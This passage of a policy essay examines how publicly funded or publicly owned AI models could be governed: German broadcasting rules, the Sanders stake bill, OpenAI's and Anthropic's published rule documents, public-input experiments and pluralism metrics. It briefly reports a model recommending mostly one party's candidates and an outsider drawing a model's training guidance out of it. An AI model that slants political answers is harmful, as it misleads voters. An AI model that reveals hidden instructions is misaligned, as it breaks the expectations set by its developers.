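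Catching up would be extremely expensive. Current AI, the international partnership that runs Alpha Chat, aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative, an average of $500 million a year. Amazon said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, much of it in AI.

Public money is also split among several projects. Spain has the ALIA model family, an EU-backed project produced EuroLLM, and Singapore has SEA-LION, one version of which builds on Apertus. Several teams are therefore cleaning similar data and solving similar engineering problems. This duplication is wasteful if the aim is one excellent model, but it has some value for plurality, because a government that captured one project wouldn't control the others.

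### An "Airbus for AI"

Public AI promotes a proposal for several countries to pool their money and build an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory formed from their existing national laboratories and leading companies. The model is the aircraft maker that France and Germany founded in 1970, when no single European manufacturer could keep up with its American competitors.

If ten countries each contributed what Switzerland spent on Apertus, they could train a model with ten times as much computation as Apertus used. That would still be only about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from 2025. A joint AI project modelled on Airbus would need a budget of many billions every year, and Airbus took decades of subsidies to catch up with Boeing. Sharing work among countries also created problems for Airbus. In 2006, incompatible design software at its French and German sites contributed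 to wiring faults that badly delayed the A380.

A joint project is harder for any one government to influence politically than a national one. A minister in Madrid who wanted the model to treat Catalan independence differently would have to persuade the other governments or make the change without their noticing. But governments might trade favours, and combining ten projects into one would leave users with fewer independent models.

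The better compromise seems to be sharing the expensive parts, such as chips, data preparation and the first stage of training, while several teams do their own post-training and publish the results. No single team would then decide how all the models discuss politics, though the models would probably still share some errors because they learned from the same text.

### What Germany's rules for broadcasters would require

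A government that funds a model can influence it by threatening to withdraw the money. Germany has spent decades trying to solve this problem for public broadcasting.

ZDF is one of the country's national public broadcasters. A large television council supervises its programmes, and a smaller administrative council supervises its management. In 2009, ZDF's director-general wanted to extend the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. He needed nine of the 14 votes on the administrative council and got seven. Critics accused conservative politicians of forcing Brender out. Federal and state governments held six of the 14 seats, enough to block any such appointment if they voted together.

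Two German states then challenged the rules, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 25 March 2014. It accepted that politicians may sit on a broadcaster's councils, but held that people close to the state may fill no more than a third of the seats on each body and its committees. This group includes ministers, members of parliament, mayors and people whom political parties send. They held 44% of the 77 seats on ZDF's television council. Governments may not decisively influence who fills the other seats. Members must be free from instructions, nobody may dismiss them without a serious reason, and the public must be able to learn what the councils discuss. One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought a third was still far too much.

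The same court set the rules on funding in other decisions. In 1994 it held that politicians must not use the household broadcasting fee to influence programmes. An independent commission of experts works out how much the broadcasters need, and the states may depart from its figure only for narrow reasons that they can justify. In 2021 the court imposed an increase of 86 cents a month that the state of Saxony-Anhalt had blocked.

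**Appointments.** A public AI institution built on these principles might have a council of 30, with at most ten ministers, legislators or party nominees. Universities, libraries, journalists' associations, consumer groups and similar bodies would choose the other 20 themselves. If important decisions needed 20 votes, the ten political members could neither pass nor block one on their own.

The ETH Board would fail this test because the Swiss government appoints its members. Few of them are politicians, but the German court requires that governments not choose the independent members either. The government's role in appointments matters little while the board oversees universities whose academic freedom the Swiss constitution protects, but it would matter much more if millions of people asked Apertus about referendums.

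**Funding.** An expert commission could set the institution's budget for several years at a time, so that a parliament could not cut it after an unwelcome answer. Computer time would need protection too. Training needs thousands of chips at once, so a supercomputing centre could delay a model by months if it gave the team's slot to weather forecasters, even with the budget unchanged. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Ibrahim that people disagree about how to allocate them.

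Council members could serve a single six-year term, with a third leaving every two years. An elected government could then replace only a few of the political members at once, and the rest would not have to worry about reappointment. The court did not prescribe a term length, and protection against dismissal matters more than the exact length.

The comparison with ZDF fails in several ways. Members of a television council can watch the same programme as everyone else, but a chatbot answers each user privately, so an AI council would need its own staff to put fixed sets of questions to the chatbot every day. Broadcasters also employ hundreds of journalists who may resist or leak an improper order, whereas a single engineer can edit a system prompt. The council would therefore need a public log of every edit and who approved it.

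The council's authority would also cover only the official version of Apertus. Anyone can download the model and change it, so even a carefully balanced council couldn't keep other people's versions balanced. ZDF doesn't have this problem, because nobody can re-edit its evening news and broadcast the result as an equally good alternative. But the ability to download Apertus also makes capture by the state less dangerous, since users could go back to an older copy.

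Finally, these rules work only if governments obey the courts. An American public model might have to satisfy Trump's order against "ideological dogmas" in AI the government buys. A one-third limit on political members would also do little if the president could dismiss the other members.

### Senator Sanders's 50% stake

Government shares in the leading AI companies would avoid the capability gap, since the public would own part of the best models. On 18 June 2026, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to do this through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, according to 杨's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

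*US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5% a year would total $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for everyone in the country. The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

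Sanders argues that a handful of extremely rich people should not control a technology this important. He also says that AI companies have kept Congress from regulating them by threatening to spend unlimited money against members who try. McNeal argues that it is unfair for companies to train their models on text and images made by millions of people and keep the profits, as they have so far.

The government would get voting shares, as many board seats as the other owners combined, and power to block decisions that harm the public. Half the votes would let it stop a merger or the election of a director, and half the board seats would let it block the appointment of a chief executive or the approval of a budget. It could not force through its own choices, because the other directors could block them too, and a tied board would leave the existing management in place.

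The board would rarely vote on a change to a system prompt, so an owner like Musk could still make one overnight. But the government's directors could threaten to hold up something the chief executive wanted until the model's answers changed. The phrase "harm the public" is broad enough that one administration might apply it to a model that helps people make weapons, and the next to a model that criticises the administration.

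The members of an independent commission would manage the fund and decide how to use the votes. Their independence would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss them. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's dismissal of members of two supposedly independent federal boards stand while they challenged it. The German rule would at least require other institutions to choose most of the commissioners.

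Even a well-designed commission would weaken plurality, because it would own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and their largest American rivals, and would have directors on all their boards. A user who checked ChatGPT against Claude would be comparing models from two companies with the same largest shareholder. The commission would also have little reason to want its companies to compete hard with each other.

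### OpenAI's 5% proposal

OpenAI's proposed public stake of 5% is a tenth the size of Sanders's. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and an annual dividend at Sanders's rate would pay each American about $7.

A 5% shareholder with ordinary voting rights can ask questions and vote but can't block much. It would have even less power at OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. If the shares carried votes and the Treasury held them, an official whom the president can fire would decide how to use those votes. An independent fund could leave that decision to trustees.

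The terms of such a deal can matter more than the percentage. When the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government owns no ordinary stock in US Steel, but a single "golden share" lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. A 5% stake in OpenAI could follow either example.

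A small stake could also give the company influence over the government. Officials who present the shares as a benefit for every citizen will not want to explain a fall in their value. OpenAI would gain some political goodwill in return for the shares, which may be a fair exchange.

### When the regulator owns the company

Under either plan, a government that regulates AI companies would make money when they did well. If officials delayed several models over safety concerns and the fund in Sanders's bill lost 2% of its value as a result, the fund would lose $140 billion and each person's dividend would fall by about $20 a year. Voters would see this small loss in their payments, but they would not see the accident that the delay prevented.

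In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, Kimball (2026) calls it a recipe for disaster to combine government control with an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The incentive could also harm competitors. A free open-weight model that took customers from OpenAI would reduce the fund's value, as would a successful American version of Apertus, and the government might then find safety reasons to restrict them. The government is also a large customer, and under the release arrangements of 2026 it could influence when each company's models came out.

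Supporters can reply that the federal government already has this conflict of interest. It taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains when AI companies prosper, and this isn't usually thought to stop it from regulating them. That is a fair point about money, but tax revenue goes into a general budget, whereas an AI dividend would come from a few named companies. Taxing a company also doesn't give the government a seat on its board.

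Norway's oil fund shows how a state can own shares with less of this conflict. The fund invests only abroad, so Norway's government seldom regulates the companies in which it holds shares. The fund may hold no more than 10% of a company's voting shares, and it announces how it will vote before shareholders' meetings. An American AI fund could adopt the 10% limit and announce its votes in advance, but it could not invest only abroad, because most of the companies are American.

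Sanders wants to share AI companies' profits and stop dangerous decisions, and his bill would give both jobs to the same body. Non-voting shares would share the profits without giving officials a new way to influence what models say. To stop dangerous decisions, a law with narrow, published criteria would be easier to challenge in court than a boardroom vote.

The bill would also face a court challenge if it passed. Companies would probably argue that taking half their shares is a seizure of property rather than a tax, and in 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can tax the mere ownership of assets. A voluntary transfer like OpenAI's would avoid that dispute.

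According to 杨, Sanders had not discussed the bill with the administration when he introduced it but believed it could attract support from both parties. His belief had some basis, since Trump had said earlier in June that he supported government stakes in leading AI companies. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

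## Public input into the rules a model follows

Asking people which rules a model should follow gives the public a more direct say than government ownership of shares in AI companies would, because officials or trustees would decide how to vote the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, and both have tried asking outsiders what such rules should be.

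### What the two companies publish

OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's own system messages, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then users' requests. At the lowest level are guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction.

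The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a side. A sample answer about raising taxes on the wealthy gives the benefits and then the drawbacks. An answer that made the full case for leaving a trade bloc but gave only one line to the case for staying would break these rules.

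Neutrality is only a default in OpenAI's Model Spec, and businesses that build on its models can switch it off. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know. OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through ChatGPT's system messages. Bias added in post-training would break the general rule against steering but not this commitment, which covers only system messages.

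On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and "human agency", according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, along with the "red-line principles" that contain the promise about ChatGPT.

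Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. They want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, so by default it should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms and generally not volunteer its political opinions. As with OpenAI, businesses can change these defaults. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. That could make Claude a check on Anthropic, but a weak one, since Anthropic can rewrite the text and retrain the model. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and Anthropic has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

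The rules on political balance probably affect more people than any rule against endorsing candidates. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that about 5.75% of American conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

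Employees decide what goes into OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote much of the rest. Both companies have given up copyright in the texts, so anyone can copy or rewrite them, but only each company can change the version it uses in training. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law. The comparison is generous, because a national constitution limits the government and courts can enforce it, whereas these documents mainly contain instructions for the model and the company can amend them whenever it likes.

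### Whether the model obeys

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes how they should behave up to three months in the future. A user who sees ChatGPT break a rule therefore cannot tell whether training has not yet caught up with the Spec, training went wrong, or someone ordered the model to behave differently.

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. Outsiders can use them to look for broad failures, but so few scenarios would probably miss a slant on one referendum. Anthropic promises to disclose where Claude departs from its constitution, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Each company does most of the checking itself.

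Independent testers can still use the published text as a standard. In a sample answer in the October 2025 Spec, the model flips an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side in a debate. In Convovo's study a year later, nearly all of the major-party candidates that OpenAI's model recommended were Democrats, whereas real coin flips would have split the recommendations about evenly. This doesn't prove that the model broke the Spec, because the example was not about elections and OpenAI had revised the Spec by then. But without a published text, OpenAI's critics would have had no stated rule to compare the result with.

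Outsiders have also found rules before a company published them. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution Anthropic released in January is more than ten times as long as Opus 4.5's published system prompt. People who had read only the prompt had therefore missed most of the written guidance behind Claude's answers.

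### The 2023 experiment

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology, tried to write a constitution from public votes. They recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. They screened out people with no familiarity with AI, so the sample did not quite represent the public.

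Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 per person on average, so most people never saw most of the statements.

The researchers then removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, unclear or duplicates. The software sorted participants into two groups based on their votes. The groups agreed on most statements, but some participants wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual preferences, while others wanted individual liberty to come first. The researchers kept statements with high support in both groups, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. For instance, a demand that the AI not be racist would become an instruction to choose the least racist response.

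About half of the ideas in the public version overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. It also tended to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, using a method called constitutional AI. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. An AI model then does much of the human raters' work in post-training by choosing which of two answers better fits a principle.

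The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which include age, disability and religion. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused. The two models' answers to political survey questions reflected similar ideologies. Only one model was trained on each text, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the public's values and how much from the researchers' editing.

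The experiment had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024, the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

### How the counting rule picks the winner

Researchers can change the outcome of such an exercise without changing a single vote. Imagine 1,000 participants, with 700 in group A and 300 in group B, and room for one principle:

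| Proposed principle | Group A in favour | Group B in favour | All participants | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct false beliefs even when the user did not ask | 90% | 30% | 72% | 0.270 |
| Give each side's main arguments on disputed questions | 65% | 70% | 66.5% | 0.455 |
| Never comment on a user's moral views | 30% | 95% | 49.5% | 0.285 |

If the most popular principle is adopted, the model will correct people's beliefs without being asked, although 70% of group B did not support this. Only the principle about giving each side's arguments qualifies if a majority in both groups is required.

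The 2023 experiment used a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together each group's level of support, as in the last column. (The full formula includes a small correction for statements with few votes.) Here it also favours giving each side's arguments, but it ranks the ban on moral comments above the correction of false beliefs, although 225 fewer people support the ban.

For a model that serves the whole country, it makes sense to stop a large group from imposing its preferences on a small one. But the method also lets a small group block a rule that most people want, and it protects only minorities that the software detects. If disabled people vote like everyone else on most statements, the software will not identify them as a group, and the majority can still outvote them on accessibility.

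### OpenAI's exercise and what came after it

OpenAI used a different method in 2025, which it called collective alignment. It asked just over 1,000 people in various countries to rank several possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings mostly agreed, and the company used the disagreements to draft possible changes to the Spec.

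OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the Spec's update of 12 September 2025 included clearer wording in the sections on safety limits and truth-seeking, and several other improvements based on the exercise. Participants also favoured letting the model write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass targeting. It put off allowing erotica for adults, which participants had also favoured.

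OpenAI's refusal on political content was probably wise, but it shows how little power the participants had when the company disagreed with them. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the refusals and published the data, so outsiders can see where it overruled people.

Neither company seems to have repeated its exercise in 2026. OpenAI updated the Spec in August and October, and the August notes mention no public vote or survey. Anthropic's closest equivalent was much larger but less specific. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many hoped for more time outside work. The answers may help a company choose products, but they do not determine how Claude should discuss a referendum. Because only Claude users were asked, people who avoid Claude out of distrust also had no say.

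### Majorities and facts

A critic of these exercises might object that majorities are often wrong. In most years since the early 1990s, most Americans polled by Gallup have said that crime was rising nationally, although it usually fell. A model that took its facts from a vote would have misinformed people about crime for decades.

One reply is that participants vote on rules of conduct, not facts. The public can decide that a model should follow the best evidence and admit uncertainty, and leave the crime figures to statisticians. The 2023 participants largely did this, asking for objectivity and balance rather than particular conclusions.

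This division of labour works for crime figures but is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as a question of fact. A rule that the model should rely on official sources could determine what it says about vaccines if the government changes its health advice, even though the rule sounds procedural. A public panel might reasonably choose a rule for handling such conflicts, like describing the disagreement and naming the sources, but it should not decide which medical study is right.

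Another reply is that leaving the public out does not remove value judgements. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values, so somebody has to. At present, OpenAI's employees mostly do this, and they may share blind spots that a more varied group would notice. This is a good argument for consulting the public about values, but it doesn't show that a majority is competent to judge evidence.

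### Three ways to include several views

A vote produces one set of rules, but a model can still represent people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. Suppose a user asks whether their country should leave a trade bloc, and polls show that 52% of voters want to stay, 40% want to leave and 8% are undecided.

A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views. Asked whether a country should leave a trade bloc, it might answer: "Supporters of leaving want the country to set its own tariffs. Supporters of staying expect exporters to lose sales if it leaves. Others would stay only if the bloc reformed its farm subsidies." The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable and how much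 space each deserves, so a developer can tilt the answer while appearing balanced.

A steerable model adapts to a view that the user chooses. If the user asks for the perspective of someone who puts national independence first, the model might answer, "You should probably vote to leave, because the bloc can overrule your parliament on trade." This respects the user's choice, but it may only reinforce what she already thinks. The model can also stereotype her if it guesses her politics from her job or religion.

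Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. If asked the question 100 times, the model would recommend staying about 52 times and leaving about 40 times, and would be undecided in the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey but poor for advising a voter, who might ask once and, by chance, be told only to leave. The model would also repeat common mistakes about as often as people make them. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard post-training can make models match the population's spread less well.

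Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, a model presents the range of reasonable views by default (Overton pluralism) and adopts a particular perspective on request (steerability). This seems the best of these options for voters, provided they know when a business has steered the model.

### Advice without appeal

Participants in both exercises could advise, but the companies chose the questions, edited the proposals and decided what to adopt. A participant who thought that the researchers had misread her statement, or that OpenAI had rejected a good idea, had nobody independent to complain to, and neither did anyone else who would use the model. The EU's complaint procedures would not help, because they cover breaches of the law rather than a company's choice of lawful principles. Cohen and Suzor's objection to company-run consultations therefore applies to both exercises.

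A company could improve on this and still write its own rules. It could give a randomly selected panel the right to propose amendments, and promise to answer each one publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date. An outside auditor could check whether the accepted changes had reached the training instructions. If a law made the panel's decisions binding, its members would need to be independent of the company, and as independent of ministers as the council of a public AI institution.

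The AI Pluralism Index is meant to measure pluralism, which Mushkani (2025) defines in *Measuring What Matters* as the degree to which affected people can shape a system's objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index gives equal weight to participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. A public consultation or feedback form earns credit only if the developer publishes what happened to the proposals.

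In the first results, based on evidence collected by September 2025, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.20. Google DeepMind, Mistral AI and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and Alibaba Cloud about 0.14. But Mushkani had evidence on only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic, with a median of about 18% across all the developers.

These scores ignore the missing indicators and average the rest. The index also has a lower bound, which counts missing evidence as zero, and an upper bound, which counts it as a perfect score. If coverage were the same in all four categories, the bounds for the two leading developers would be roughly these:

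| Developer | Missing counts as 0 | Missing ignored | Missing counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, and Anthropic's upper bound is higher than OpenAI's because more of the evidence for Anthropic is missing. So the index cannot establish which company gives outsiders more influence, though it does show that OpenAI had documented more.

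Ignoring missing evidence can also reward secrecy, because a developer that publishes one excellent audit and hides its weaker practices may outscore one that documents everything. Counting missing evidence as zero removes this advantage, and Mushkani recommends this lower-bound score to organisations buying AI systems. The score may be unfair to a developer with good private procedures, but outsiders cannot use procedures they don't know about.

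The scoring guide is also ambiguous about how to score a lack of evidence. Indicators that allow partial credit get zero when there is "no verifiable artifact", but elsewhere the guide treats unknown evidence as missing. Two coders could therefore score the same lack of evidence differently. Mushkani has a sample of the evidence coded twice to catch such disagreements.

Mushkani acknowledges that a developer could also raise its score by publishing documents that do not match its practice. The index does not test a model's answers, so a company could score well while its chatbot gave one side of a referendum a single line. But anyone can file a public challenge to a score, and a panel must record its reasons when it settles a dispute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers the public a comparable way to challenge a rule in its model's governing document.
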